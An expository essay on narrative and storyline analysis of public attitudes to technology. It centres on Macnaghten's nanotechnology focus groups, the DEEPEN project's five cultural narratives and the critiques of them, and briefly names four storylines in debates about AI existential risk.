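# Narrative and storyline analysis of public and expert attitudes toward AI risk

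## How people judge a new technology through familiar stories

Narrative analysis of attitudes to technology is the study of the stories people tell about a new invention, including who made it, what happened next, who suffered for it and what lesson follows. Social scientists used it in the 2000s to study how the public might receive nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at scales of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. Researchers have since applied related methods to artificial intelligence (AI). These methods suit AI risks because many of the risks lie in the future. People who discuss a catastrophe that hasn't happened have to describe how it would come about, and that description has most of the elements of a story.

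Macnaghten (2010), in *Researching technoscientific concerns in-the-making*, noted that most survey respondents in the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe had little or no idea what nanotechnology was, yet tended to view it fairly positively. In 2005 he held five discussion groups on the subject in Manchester and London, with people who knew just as little. Each group met twice, for two hours each time, and the members did some reading of their own in between. But they ended up pessimistic about whether anyone could govern the technology for the common good.

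People can hear the word for a technology well before the technology itself arrives, so even those who know nothing about it may have come across it somewhere. Making Science Public's *Anticipating public reactions to emerging sciences and technologies* (2018) describes how its writer first noticed nanotechnology around 2003, when her son was playing a computer game with "nano-armour" in it. The same post quotes Howard Lovy, then editor of the trade magazine *Small Times*, who said in 2004 that nanotechnology as a cultural idea was "a little bit of fact and a whole lot of imagination".

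### Three explanations of where the views come from

In the first session of one of Macnaghten's groups, London women with school-age children liked the idea of anti-wrinkle creams that contained nanoparticles. Then they heard that scientists were unsure how toxic the particles might be, and one woman, Rochelle, said she "wouldn't touch it now with a barge pole".

Psychologists would look first at mental shortcuts (heuristics) and feelings (affect). Paul Slovic, the best-known researcher in this tradition, studied how people perceive risks as different as those of nuclear power, surgery, pesticides and swimming. Undark's *To sway skeptics first listen* (2018) recounts that nuclear power evoked dread, and that people saw it as unknown, uncontrollable, unfair in its effects and potentially catastrophic. On this account, a person judges a technology by a feeling, or by the nearest thing she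 already knows, rather than by adding up the evidence. Rochelle's cream went from pleasant to dreadful because its danger became invisible and unknown, the qualities Slovic would point to.

If people judge an unfamiliar technology mainly by mental shortcuts, they should react quickly and individually, before any discussion, and their reactions should follow the associations of its name. That fits the survey results fairly well. Macnaghten himself suggests that respondents were reacting to the broadly pleasant connotations of the word "technology". Problems arise when officials treat the shortcut as a defect in the public. MacGillivray and Pidgeon (2017) complain that a skewed reading of the psychology, in which the citizen is a "cognitive miser" who saves mental effort, has spread through risk management despite old doubts about whether it holds outside the laboratory. They see this as a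 revival of the "deficit model", the view that people object to technology because they lack knowledge.

Other researchers study the conversation itself. What Rochelle said depended on who else was in the room. After her outburst, another woman, Victoria, said that buyers trust the products they are given and discover the problems afterwards. Renee added that cosmetics face weaker controls than drugs. Rochelle then asked why nobody kept such creams off the market until more was known, and Victoria answered that there was too much money in it. Within a minute or so, the group had moved from discussing a face cream to discussing the industry's motives, and no single speaker had led the change. If this is how opinions form, groups with different members should reach different conclusions about the same technology, and the same woman might say something else to her doctor.

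The cultural explanation is that people judge a new technology through stories they already know. The women in London already knew the plot in which a company sells something untested and the public finds out too late, and they applied it to nanotechnology. Kearnes, Macnaghten and Davies (2014), in *Narrative, Nanotechnology and the Accomplishment of Public Responses*, defend this approach against its two rivals. They argue that survey researchers presume individuals hold distinct and fairly stable attitudes, while researchers who study conversation focus so much on people reasoning together that they overlook the culture that supplies the material. If Kearnes and his colleagues are right, groups who have never met should tell the same stories about an unfamiliar technology, and about other technologies too.

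Macnaghten's groups judged nanotechnology largely through familiar stories. He found a dense array of concerns, "few specific or unique to nanotechnology", and later work in the same line sorted such talk into five recurring cultural narratives, including opening Pandora's box. But agreement between the five groups is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all consisted of people already active in community or political matters, and they all saw the same materials. These set out three visions of nanotechnology, including a sceptical one in which the technology runs out of control. Participants also kept mentioning real events involving genetically modified food, mad cow disease and the hospital infection MRSA. People who had lived through those events in Britain had grounds for suspicion that didn't depend on stories like Pandora's box, so it is harder to tell a cultural narrative from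 a memory of actual failures than the theory tends to imply.

The explanations can all be partly true. *Public views on transformative technologies* finds social, psychological and moral influences on opinion across a range of new technologies, and no single way of measuring them. Rochelle's feelings may determine how strongly she reacts, her neighbours what she says next, and a familiar story whom she blames. Each explanation requires researchers to collect different evidence: ratings from individuals on their own, detailed transcripts of talk, or plots that recur across groups.

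### What counts as a narrative

Studies of AI risk use "narrative" loosely, for anything from a slogan to a world view. Here it means an account with characters, a sequence of events, a cause that links them, and a moral. *Discourse, framing and narrative*, a comparison of three methods of policy analysis, treats "story" and "narrative" as synonyms and defines a story as a description of events involving characters, human or otherwise, in a setting of time and place. The plot supplies the cause and the moral. The article quotes a simple example, the political scientist Deborah Stone's "story of decline": things were good, they got worse, they are now intolerable, and something has to be done. The last step is the moral, and a listener who has accepted the first three will find it hard to reject. A *cultural narrative* is a story of this kind that people across a culture already know and use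 to make sense of something new.

It helps to take one plain sentence, "AI systems are becoming more capable every year", and recast it.

- **Attitude:** "It worries me how capable AI systems are becoming."
- **Argument:** "AI systems are becoming more capable faster than anyone can test them, so companies should slow down."
- **Metaphor:** "AI is a runaway train."
- **Frame:** "The growing capability of AI is a safety problem."
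- **Narrative:** "A company in a hurry to beat its rivals kept making its AI more capable, ignored the engineers who warned it, and lost control, and the rest of us paid."
- **Storyline:** "We've opened Pandora's box."

An attitude is an evaluation and doesn't have to involve events. An argument gives reasons for a conclusion, and people can accept it without picturing anyone doing anything. A metaphor applies the qualities of one thing to another.

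Frames are harder to distinguish from stories. The communication scholar Robert Entman, in a definition *Discourse, framing and narrative* also quotes, says that to frame an issue is to select certain aspects of it and make them prominent, in order to promote a particular definition of the problem, explanation of its cause, moral judgment or remedy. A frame can therefore include a cause and a moral, as a story can, but it doesn't need people or a sequence of events. Someone who calls AI a safety problem has framed it but hasn't yet told a story about it.

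A *storyline* is a condensed version of a narrative's plot, and it works only if the listener can fill in the rest. "Pandora's box" is grammatically a metaphor, but it counts as a storyline when the audience recalls a curious person opening a lid and releasing harms that nobody can put back. This matters for *coding*, the labelling of passages by theme, frame or narrative, because two careful coders may disagree about how much of the plot a short phrase carries. Some writers don't distinguish between these terms. The Royal Society, for example, switches from "narratives" to "framings" on a web page about AI narratives without noting any difference.

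### Four theories of shared stories

People can understand "Pandora's box" without having read the myth. The philosopher Agnes Heller offered an explanation in an essay on European ideas of freedom. She used the term *master narrative* for a founding story that members of a culture keep returning to. The Greek word *arche* means both a beginning and a ruling power, and Heller applied both senses to these stories, which are where a culture's imagination starts and also govern it. A later story that alludes to a master narrative gains authority from it, and listeners feel the allusion without needing an explanation. They don't have to know the original because they live among retellings of it. Few people who speak of Pandora's box know that Hesiod, writing in the eighth or seventh century BC, gave her a jar, but they understand the phrase anyway.

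There is some dispute about why people apply old stories to new technologies. Kearnes, Macnaghten and Davies argue that people use these stories because the dilemmas in them are still relevant, not because the public is simply looking backwards. They also find that people use them inventively and sometimes playfully. *The wisdom of negativity* traces the tragic tone of such talk to a "cultural deficit", meaning that modern societies lack an agreed world view and the rituals that once guided people through change. Transcripts of people discussing face cream would be difficult to use as a test of this explanation, because it concerns a whole civilisation.

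Maarten Hajer, a Dutch political scientist, studied the role of stories in politics through the controversy over acid rain. *Acid Rain* (Hajer, 2020) calls the issue an "emblem" in the 1970s and 1980s, meaning that people understood the wider environmental problem through it, so a dispute about acidification was also a dispute about how to make environmental policy at all. Hajer's main idea is the *discourse coalition*, a group of actors who may differ in interests and beliefs but use the same storylines. The definition also includes the storylines themselves and the practices in which actors use them, such as hearings, expert reports and negotiations. In the rival theory of "advocacy coalitions", from the political scientist Paul Sabatier, shared beliefs and policy preferences hold a coalition together, whereas in Hajer's theory a shared phrase can do so.

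Around the turn of the century, Dutch workers, employers, feminists, and Socialist, Christian and Liberal parties all agreed to bring a "life-course perspective" into social security, so that the system would anticipate how people wanted to divide their time between work, care, education and leisure. *Christians, Feminists, Liberals, Socialists, Workers and Employers* attributes this unlikely agreement to its central storyline, which each group could interpret in its own way. Smith and Kern, in *The transitions storyline in Dutch environmental policy*, found that a storyline about "transitions" to sustainability succeeded because it was flexible enough to suit prevailing institutional priorities, but that this flexibility also left it open to capture once institutions adopted it.

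A researcher who fears human extinction and a company that wants its competitors to need a licence could both say that AI is too dangerous to leave unregulated. A count of who says this would group them together without showing what either believes.

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies, defines *sociotechnical imaginaries* as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people believe they can reach through advances in science and technology. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) quotes her definition but also applies the term to feared futures, as other researchers now do. "Institutionally stabilized" is the demanding condition, because a vision in one person's manifesto doesn't meet it until ministries or laboratories base their work or budgets on it. Government policy documents come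 closer to meeting it, and the paper cites a study by Bareis and Katzenbach of such documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive but proposed different responses.

The Narrative Policy Framework, which Elizabeth Shanahan, Michael Jones and Mark McBeth helped to develop in American policy studies, takes stories apart so that researchers can compare them. Its elements are:

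- a *setting*, the space and time in which the action takes place;
- *characters*, typically victims whom the problem harms, villains who cause the harm (on purpose or otherwise), and heroes who bring relief or promise it;
- a *plot*, which connects the elements;
- a *moral*, which in a policy narrative is the solution the teller wants.

The last item is narrower than the moral of a fable. "Pride goes before a fall" won't do, whereas "license the laboratories" will.

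These theories ask for different material, and a good deal of confusion comes from using data suited to one in support of another.

| Theory | Unit of study | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Master narrative (Heller) | A founding story and its later echoes | Canonical texts, and later talk or writing that draws on them |
| Storyline and discourse coalition (Hajer) | A condensed plot, its users and their practices | Documents, debates, news and interviews, with speakers identified, preferably over years |
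| Sociotechnical imaginary (Jasanoff) | A shared vision built into institutions | Laws, policy papers, budgets and official speeches, often from several countries |
| Narrative Policy Framework | A single policy narrative and its parts | Many texts coded for the same elements, or experiments that vary one element |

This kind of analysis can require a lot of data. *Analyzing transitions through the lens of discourse networks* (2021) used two daily newspapers from 2000 to 2020 to follow the struggle over Germany's exit from coal. It found an anti-coal coalition that stayed stable and relied mainly on a storyline about climate change. According to the article, the 2020 decision to phase out coal can be interpreted as that coalition's success. Hajer and Versteeg (2005), in *A decade of discourse analysis of environmental politics*, list answering "how" questions and illuminating mechanisms among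 the strengths of discourse analysis. The article's wording is suitably careful, because twenty years of newspapers can't show whether Germany would have kept its coal plants without the storyline.

### Existential risk and four storylines about AI

Much of the debate about AI concerns *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A large part of what people say about this risk follows four storylines.

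In the *loss-of-control storyline*, AI becomes more capable than its makers, escapes their control and causes a catastrophe unless people restrain its development or make it safe. In the *acceleration storyline*, AI will solve great problems, and the main danger is delay or excessive regulation. In the *present-harm storyline*, AI already harms people through bias, surveillance, exploitation and concentrated power, and talk of distant catastrophe hides these harms. In the *balanced storyline*, present harms and possible catastrophes both deserve attention and need not compete for it.

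Oldenburg and Papyshev's three groups (existential-risk proponents, accelerationists and critical scholars of AI) correspond to the first three of these storylines. The balanced storyline matches none of their groups and is the least like a story, since it has no obvious villain.

None of the plots is unique to AI. The Open University's *Evolving discourses concerning environmental decision making and sustainable development* quotes the political theorist John Dryzek's summary of "survivalism", a strand of environmental thought: human demands on ecosystems threaten to explode out of control, and only draconian action can curb them. The loss-of-control storyline about AI is nearly the same, with machines in place of human demands. The resemblance doesn't show whether either fear is justified. Ecosystems do sometimes collapse, and a warning that follows a familiar plot can still be right.

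### Expressing, organising, causing

Suppose someone hears about a new AI system and says, "It's Frankenstein all over again." A researcher might conclude at least three things from this, and writers on the subject don't keep them distinct.

The weakest claim is that the story *expresses* her attitude. On this reading, she was already uneasy and used Frankenstein to say so. Without the novel, she would be just as uneasy but would put it differently. A transcript or an open-ended survey answer is enough to support this claim.

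A stronger claim is that the story *organises* her attitude. Wherever her unease came from, Frankenstein leads her to see the problem as an ambitious inventor who won't take responsibility for what he made, and the remedy as holding inventors responsible. A neighbour who is equally worried but thinks in terms of the rich getting richer will care more about who owns the system. To support this claim, a researcher needs to show that equally worried people who think in terms of different stories identify different culprits or want different policies. Even then, people might have preferred a policy first and adopted the story afterwards.

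The strongest claim is that the story causes the attitude, so that a person who hadn't heard it would think differently. The clearest evidence comes from a *survey experiment*, in which randomly chosen groups see different material before they answer the same questions. If one group reads a story about an AI disaster and the other reads nothing, any difference in their answers might come from the facts in the story or from the reminder that disasters are possible. A more informative experiment compares the story with a plain text that contains the same facts.

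Rochelle's sharp change of mind shows the limits of focus group evidence. The talk that followed had a recognisable plot, but a moderator had also just given her new information about toxicity in front of the others. The transcript is good evidence that a story helped the group organise its objections, but not that the story produced them.

Macnaghten's account of genetically modified crops shows a similar gap at the national level. Discussion groups in Britain were already deeply ambivalent about the crops in 1996, two years before the public controversy began. Macnaghten calls the relationship between this early ambivalence and the later controversy "complicated and uneven", and puts much of the blame on institutions that refused to treat the public's reactions as reasonable.

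The Royal Society's page makes the causal claim more freely, stating that narratives "can determine what is salient" about a technology and can affect the course of its development. Its main example is the 1954 promise by Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, that nuclear power would be "too cheap to meter", a phrase critics of nuclear power still bring up. This is decent evidence that a promise can give opponents a standard to judge a technology by for decades, which is a form of organising, but it is not evidence that the promise turned anyone against nuclear power.

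Stories could also have effects without changing many minds. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev, Bareis and Katzenbach describe a "lock-in" in which national visions of AI attract investment, the investment then requires a return, and the promise has to be kept. Through lock-in, a story that persuaded a few ministers might matter more than one that slightly shifted the views of a million people, and an opinion survey would not detect this influence.

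Davies, Halpern and colleagues, in *Science stories as culture*, describe science communication as both shaped by cultural stories and helping to shape them, so a scientist who warns of a Frankenstein has usually heard the story first as a member of the public. Such widespread familiarity with these stories also limits experiments. Researchers can give half of a sample a new story about AI, but they cannot recruit a control group that hasn't grown up with the old ones, because almost everyone has.

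## The narrative method and the five stories found in nanotechnology focus groups

Researchers can listen to people discuss a technology that is new to them and note which stories they use, although they can't find a public that grew up without Pandora or Frankenstein. Phil Macnaghten, of Durham University's geography department, designed group discussions for this purpose in 2005. He and his colleagues have also used versions of the method to study attitudes to genetically modified (GM) crops, animal biotechnology and solar radiation management, which means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight away.

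### How the method works

Macnaghten planned the discussions around four problems with studying public attitudes to nanotechnology. Most people did not know what it was. Most of its applications were still only promises. It operates at a scale nobody can picture; a nanometre is to a metre as a marble is to the Earth. Its promoters also assumed large ideas about progress that no experiment could test, such as the idea that people ought to escape their natural limits.

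Across their projects, the researchers have worked in roughly the same six steps.

1. They form small groups of people who share some experience, such as raising children or managing a business, and who know little about the technology. The shared experience gives a group something to reason from, and differences between groups allow a comparison.
2. They open with everyday life. Groups on GM crops began with what people ate, groups on animal biotechnology with people's own dealings with animals, and groups on solar radiation management with the weather.
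3. They show each group rival visions of the technology, taken from what governments, companies and critics already say about it, and encourage people to discuss how credible these are.
4. They leave a gap between two sessions. In 2005 the participants used it to look nanotechnology up, talk to friends and colleagues, and keep a journal.
5. They read the transcripts closely. They want to know what kinds of story people tell, whether the stories come from experience or from books, films and games, and how people argue over them.
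6. They name the recurring storylines and compare them between groups.

The last step takes the most judgment. In 2005 Neil, a participant in a group of professional men, said that nanotechnology was "accelerating the evolution of disasters". He was sure it would get "out of the cage" and adapt, and he cited GM "super weeds" as a precedent. His remark describes a sequence of events but has no villain or stated moral, so an analyst could file it under Pandora's box, nature's revenge or accidents in general. Macnaghten took it as a sign that people saw hubris in the technology, which is a fair reading but not the only possible one.

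Nordmann and Macnaghten (2010), in *Engaging Narratives and the Limits of Lay Ethics*, explain that the researchers on their later project checked such readings by criticising one another's. They say they wanted the groups to provide a range of meanings, not a statistically representative sample, and looked for people on the social "fault-lines" where disputes about nanotechnology might start. A handful of groups can therefore show that a story is available to people and that they find it useful, but not how many people would tell it.

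The researchers generally put strangers together in their focus groups. Critics object that this creates a public that doesn't exist anywhere else and has little context to draw on. The researchers reply that they are studying how concerns form, and that strangers who share relevant experience talk in rich detail. The 2005 transcripts support at least the second point.

### Five groups in Manchester and London

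Besides Neil's group, which included doctors, architects and civil servants, Macnaghten recruited a group of professional women (mostly middle managers), a group of mothers with children at school, and two mixed groups, one with political interests and one interested in technology. All five groups met in the late summer of 2005.

Macnaghten's stimulus material presented nanotechnology in three ways, the first two drawn from its supporters. The first, used by the European Commission and a British parliamentary committee, described it as a new science that would bring breakthroughs in many industries. The second described it as a revolution that would extend people's senses and bodies beyond their natural limits, a vision he associates above all with American policy and a report from the US National Science Foundation. The third came from campaigners and sceptics, who warned of unknown risks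 to health and the environment and of a technology running out of control.

The groups typically began knowing little about nanotechnology. Alistair, in the political group, had read that scientists had "written their names in atoms" and thought this was cool, but had no idea what they were doing. People were then surprised at how much governments and companies were already spending. They became enthusiastic, especially about medical uses, then uneasy about problems nobody had foreseen, and finally pessimistic about governance.

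People were pessimistic less about the products than about who would control them. They expected powerful organisations, driven by profit, to decide the pace and direction of the technology without giving them a say. The revolutionary vision itself also troubled them. Rochelle, one of the mothers, described it as a world where everything is "100% perfect and plastic". Several groups thought development should slow down until scientific advance matched public values again.

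Other worries were about the body. A woman called Julie said that in the past you would see anything that was going to invade your body. People can't see a particle in face cream, and Macnaghten compares this worry to the unease about GM food, which people also couldn't detect by texture, smell or appearance.

### DEEPEN

The European Commission paid for a larger study between 2006 and 2009 under the name DEEPEN (Deepening Ethical Engagement and Participation with Emerging Nanotechnologies). It brought together social scientists and philosophers from Durham, Coimbra, Darmstadt and Twente. Davies, Macnaghten and colleagues (2009), in *Reconfiguring Responsibility*, describe six British groups of six to eight people, which makes between 36 and 48 in all:

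- members of a church;
- students active on the environment and social justice;
- women who used organic products and alternative therapies;
- men who were confident supporters of technology;
- people involved in their local community;
- people with authority in their workplaces.

The Coimbra team held four Portuguese focus groups with people already committed to patients' organisations or to causes such as the environment, consumer rights, human rights and social justice.

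Each group first met for an evening of about three hours. Participants discussed technology's role in their lives, then material about nanotechnology and the visions surrounding it. Two groups at a time later attended a Saturday workshop. In the morning, the groups worked separately. Each chose what it felt was the most pressing concern for the future and turned it into a performance or presentation. In the afternoon, the groups performed for each other and discussed what could change.

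The researchers borrowed partly from Augusto Boal, the Brazilian dramatist who created the Theatre of the Oppressed. They hoped that acting would bring out intuitions and feelings that people wouldn't put into an argument, and the "tacit narratives" behind them. But people who have to act out their most pressing concern will produce characters, a plot and probably a disaster, whether or not they had been thinking in stories beforehand. The evening discussions are therefore better evidence than the workshops for the claim that people bring stories to the subject unprompted.

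The choice of groups was a strength because a shared outlook can't easily explain concerns common to churchgoers, environmental students and male technology enthusiasts. In *All things weird and scary*, Davies, Kearnes and Macnaghten concentrated on what the church group said but still found key themes common to all the participants.

### The five narratives

DEEPEN's researchers concluded that five cultural narratives structured the discussions in both countries. The researchers describe the plots more fully than the morals, some of which the reader has to infer. The remarks quoted below come from the 2005 groups, so they illustrate the narratives but aren't the evidence DEEPEN derived them from.

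**Be careful what you wish for.** People get exactly what they wanted, and it leads to a disaster they hadn't imagined. The moral is to examine the wish before anyone grants it. Neil applied this story to the revolutionary vision by supposing that all its promises came true. If nobody died of illness or old age, he said, "we won't be able to move on this planet", however efficient the new trains were. Davies and colleagues found this story especially powerful against promises that seemed both seductive and boundless.

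In **Opening Pandora's box**, somebody opens a tempting but forbidden box and releases harms into the world. The moral is to leave some things alone, or at least to set limits before starting. Neil's remark about the cage fits this story. The researchers link it to Bhopal, Three Mile Island and thalidomide. These were real failures of technology, so a person who tells the story may be generalising from the news as much as repeating a myth.

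**Messing with nature.** In this story, people cross a boundary they ought to respect, such as the one between living and non-living things, to redesign nature for their own purposes. In some versions, nature then takes revenge. Renee, another of the London mothers, compared skin to fruit, which also wrinkles with time, and objected to "fiddling with that natural process". The moderator asked whether she thought skin should be allowed to wrinkle. Her objection contrasted with the group's first session, when it had liked the idea of an anti-wrinkle cream.

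In the **kept in the dark** story, powerful people make the decisions, and everyone else finds out too late to object. The implied moral is that the public should have a say earlier. Toni, from the same group, expected her generation to be the one to test nanotechnology, and that if it all went wrong, "we'll be the guinea pigs".

**The rich get richer and the poor get poorer.** Inventors promise something green or socially useful, but commercial interests decide what gets made, and the benefits go to big business and people who already have power. The moral is to ask who will profit before believing the promise. The closest remark in the 2005 transcripts is from a man called Paul, who feared "dark futures" in which some children were enhanced and others were not. The match is imperfect because Paul didn't say that money would decide which children were enhanced, but Macnaghten reports that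 the groups expected nanotechnology to make global inequality worse. Davies and colleagues add that people also knew they were often "the rich" themselves, the customers for whom companies design new technology, which the plot leaves out.

In all five stories, people reject the idea that technological progress leads inevitably to a better society. DEEPEN's researchers often heard that idea in their interviews with scientists and industrialists, who tended to see the further development of nanotechnology as plainly good. Scientists also tended to say that their job was the science and that society or the ethicists should deal with the rest. The public groups saw the problem differently, so a better risk assessment would not answer Toni's complaint. This difference is probably the project's most useful finding for policymakers.

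The typology lacks a hopeful story. The 2005 groups went through a stage of enthusiasm, and DEEPEN recruited a group of men who were confident about technology, yet none of the five stories covers what people say when they are hopeful. Macnaghten himself mentions stories of heroic discovery and of science as salvation, which people surely know too. We can't learn from a list of five objections how often people accept the story of progress, or what makes them give it up.

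The researchers also warn against reading the five stories as opposition to nanotechnology. People wanted better medicine and worried about what nanotechnology would do to human life, often at the same time. Neil found the revolutionary vision frightening but would have welcomed nanotechnology as a cancer treatment.

### The same stories about other technologies

By 2015 the Durham researchers had compared their nanotechnology groups with their groups on other technologies. Four of the five narratives recurred throughout.

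| Narrative | Nanotechnology | GM crops | Animal biotechnology | Solar radiation management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be careful what you wish for | Strong | Rare | Rare | Rare |
| Opening Pandora's box | Present | Very frequent | Very frequent | Very frequent |
| Messing with nature | Present | Frequent | Frequent | Perhaps the central story |
| Kept in the dark | Frequent | Frequent | Frequent | Frequent |
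| The rich get richer | Most common | Most common | Present | Present |

These are verbal judgments of frequency, so they don't show how large the differences were, but the exception in the first row is still informative. A story about a wish that goes wrong requires a promise that people want and find believable enough to fear. The groups didn't believe that GM crops would feed the world or that altered animals would bring the benefits their makers described, given who was selling them. Solar radiation management wasn't attractive, since at best it would stave off something worse. Only nanotechnology came with promises that met both conditions. By the same reasoning, AI ought to revive this story, since its promoters offer cures and abundance that many people want.

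The exception also counts against the idea that the researchers simply found the same five stories wherever they looked, because a template should have produced the first narrative in every project. But one team ran all of these projects, with similar designs, so the recurrence of the other four narratives is weaker evidence than it would be if separate teams had reported it.

"The rich get richer" was most common when people discussed technologies they thought would concentrate wealth and power. "Messing with nature" dominated discussions of solar radiation management, where people doubted that scientists could foresee the harms and thought the whole planet would become an experiment.

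The researchers describe the mood of the discussions as tragic and attribute it to a loss of faith that science will bring social progress when markets decide how people use it. This may be true of the places they studied, but it isn't universal. According to Nordmann and Macnaghten, every group in Britain and Portugal concluded that nanotechnology would lead to disaster of some kind under real-world conditions, while groups in Brazil did not. It is hard to believe that Brazilians didn't know the stories of Pandora's box and the rich getting richer, so the stories alone probably don't produce pessimism. Experience of particular governments and companies, or hopes for national development, could matter more.

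*The wisdom of negativity* proposes a less gloomy way to interpret the same talk. Its method, "ecstatic reframing", has roots in art and cinema and treats a negative story as containing a positive vision. Renee's defence of wrinkles would then be a statement that ageing has a place in a good life. Renee might not recognise this as her view, and the method would be more convincing if researchers checked their reframed versions with the people who told the stories.

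### Five stories or two

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who served as a discussant on DEEPEN, thought five narratives were too many. In an extract in Davies and colleagues' report, he argues that the first three "tell the same story, a very ancient story at that", in which people want too much, overstep a sacred limit and bring evil upon themselves. He renames the three Desire, Evil and the Sacred, and says the content of the British and Portuguese interviews gave no good reason to keep them separate.

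He renames the other two Alienation and Exploitation and assigns them to a modern story. He accepts that they differ, but says both belong to a world in which "the problem of evil has become a purely human story". People who say that a company kept them in the dark, for example, don't need gods or a natural order to explain what went wrong.

Some of the focus group talk supports him. In a single speech about the revolutionary vision, Neil worried about a wish that comes true, accused nanotechnologists of trying to beat nature at its own game, and mentioned *Brave New World*. An analyst who classifies the speech as either Desire or the Sacred is making a distinction that Neil didn't make.

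But the comparison with other technologies suggests that he goes too far. "Be careful what you wish for" was rare in talk about GM crops and solar radiation management, while "Opening Pandora's box" and "Messing with nature" were both frequent. If all three were one story, they should have been common or rare in the same discussions. The first depends on temptation, and people can believe that a technology will get loose or offend nature without finding it tempting. Merging Alienation and Exploitation would also hide a difference in what people want. Someone who feels kept in the dark wants to take part in the decision, while someone who objects to the rich getting richer wants the gains distributed differently, so a public consultation might satisfy the first person and infuriate the second.

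Dupuy (2010), in *The Narratology of Lay Ethics*, criticises both the ancient and the modern narratives. He argues that people who tell the three ancient narratives fail to reckon with how science, religion and philosophy have together changed the modern world, and that the two modern narratives also need taking apart. He nevertheless wants policymakers to take the narratives seriously, because he believes laypeople have understood, without putting it in these terms, that modern technology tends towards catastrophe.

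Dupuy's reasoning depends on a distinction between two ways of thinking about the future, which Nordmann and Macnaghten set out. In "occurring" time, people see many possible futures, compare them, like some more than others and prepare for what may come. Most public consultations work this way. In "projected" time, people see one future, as fixed as the past, and act now in the belief that they must either bring it about or prevent it. The nanotechnology groups began by considering several scenarios in occurring time but ended in projected time, convinced that a disaster was coming and that the happier scenarios weren't plausible. Dupuy finds this shift more useful than any single worry the groups raised.

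Dupuy's reading is ingenious, but the groups' pessimism can't confirm that nanotechnology is heading for catastrophe. His reading is also less independent of the interviews than it seems, because Macnaghten relied heavily on Dupuy's criticism of nanotechnology when he interpreted the 2005 transcripts. For example, when one participant said, "It's like nanotechnology is the new God", Macnaghten took this as an instance of what Dupuy calls false humility, the pretence among scientists that they are doing nothing out of the ordinary. Dupuy should therefore be cautious about finding his own themes in what the participants said.

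### Thorstensen's objections and the replies

In 2014 Erik Thorstensen published a long criticism of DEEPEN. He argued that the researchers had a weak theory of what a narrative is and treated narratives as things to be discovered in the world, rather than as tools that researchers use to organise talk. He also argued that the project made claims about modernity and lay attitudes that its evidence didn't justify, and that it neglected earlier research on public perceptions. He was particularly critical of Dupuy, who he thought treated the five narratives as "self-existing entities" and regarded laypeople as out of touch with current technology, which would make Dupuy's philosophy another version of the deficit model.

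Kearnes, Macnaghten and Davies replied in the same journal, in *Narrative, Nanotechnology and the Accomplishment of Public Responses*. They say that most of the criticism comes from misunderstanding, and that Thorstensen didn't review the publications in which the project had dealt with his points. In discussing Dupuy, they call the contrast between narratives as research tools and narratives as self-existing entities spurious. They argue that the five narratives exist in the ordinary sense that they are related to much older stories, recorded in poems, folk tales and works of philosophy as guides to conduct. They also say that Dupuy shares many lay concerns and doesn't accuse the public of faulty understanding. In their reading, he sees a severe gap between those concerns, which rely partly on ancient ways of thinking, and a science that aims to control matter atom by atom.

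Their answer on method is more radical, because they reject the hope that better technique would give an objective picture of a social world that exists apart from the research. They argue that interpretation is unavoidable and that research methods help to create what they describe. *Quibbling and the Fallacy of Critical Scholarship* (2014), a second reply, agrees with Thorstensen that research on the ethical, legal and social aspects of science could do with critical examination, but doesn't find his approach constructive.

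The team's argument about Dupuy is stronger than Thorstensen's, but Thorstensen has a good case about how widely the findings apply. Davies and colleagues write that "lay publics" reject the vision of technology as inevitable progress, and that the five stories lie deep in European culture. Their evidence is ten groups in two countries, and they recruited most of the groups for their members' commitments. The same report describes surveys in which Europeans were cautiously enthusiastic about nanotechnology. Both results can be right if discussion makes people gloomier, but then the focus group finding is about people who have spent many hours on the subject, which most of the public will never do.

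The answer about interpretation also causes difficulties for the original claims. Davies and colleagues wrote that the familiarity of the five names is "a sign that they are deeply rooted within contemporary culture", but the researchers chose the names. Any analyst who labels worries with proverbs will produce a list that sounds ancient and familiar. If methods help to create what they describe, the age of the labels isn't evidence about the culture.

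Macnaghten's own account of the 2005 groups shows how much freedom the analyst has. There he gives five narratives that differ from DEEPEN's:

- *kept in the dark*, as in the later list;
- *bodily invasion*, in which invisible substances enter the body and disrupt it;
- the *Promethean* narrative, in which nature punishes scientists for their pride;
- the *artificialist* narrative, in which people who think of life as a machine end up treating one another as machines;
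- *false modesty*, in which scientists pretend that nothing special is going on.

He adds these to five more from parallel research, with names such as "slippery slope", "Trojan Horse" and "Dr Strangelove". Together with DEEPEN's list, that makes fourteen different names for stories about one technology. Only "kept in the dark" appears twice, though the Promethean narrative is close to "Messing with nature", and "it's out", from the parallel research, is close to "Opening Pandora's box". DEEPEN's five include no separate story about bodily invasion, which produced some of the most vivid talk in 2005, and the other ten include none about the rich getting richer, even though inequality worried the 2005 groups.

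It seems unlikely, then, that the focus group talk contains exactly five stories. Dupuy's suggestion that the five form a complete set, at least as a first approximation, looks especially doubtful. The underlying worries are better supported, since people across the lists fear that harms will escape control, that scientists ignore a natural order, and that decisions are made elsewhere for someone else's profit. A second team could test the boundaries between the stories by sorting the same transcripts without seeing the first team's labels. Researchers who code larger bodies of text do measure this kind of agreement between coders.

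### What the groups were responding to

Participants also drew on the material the researchers gave them. When Neil spoke of disasters getting out of the cage, he was responding to claims about accelerating human evolution "on the board there". He began his speech about a crowded planet of people who never die with "everything that's printed on there". The sceptical frame already contained a technology running out of control, which is most of the plot of Pandora's box, and the revolutionary frame described the sort of benefits that invite a warning to be careful what you wish for.

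In 2005 the moderators then encouraged people to talk about the visions and motives behind nanotechnology as well as the technology itself. In the later work, according to Nordmann and Macnaghten, they encouraged each group to consider how plausible the scenarios were given current political and economic conditions and the way governments regulate. The moderators steered participants toward these topics, so it isn't surprising that secrecy and profit came up.

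Macnaghten accepts that his design shaped the results and says "that was precisely the point". He wanted to see how people respond to the visions already circulating, and nobody forms a view of nanotechnology without outside influence. This is a reasonable defence of the 2005 study as a rehearsal for public debate. It is a weaker defence of the claim that the stories come from deep in the culture, because different visions might have brought out different stories. The usual shift from enthusiasm to pessimism may also depend partly on when participants heard about the risks. The London mothers, for example, turned against the face cream when they heard about toxicity in the second session. To separate these influences, researchers would need some groups that saw only the optimistic frames and others that heard about the risks first.

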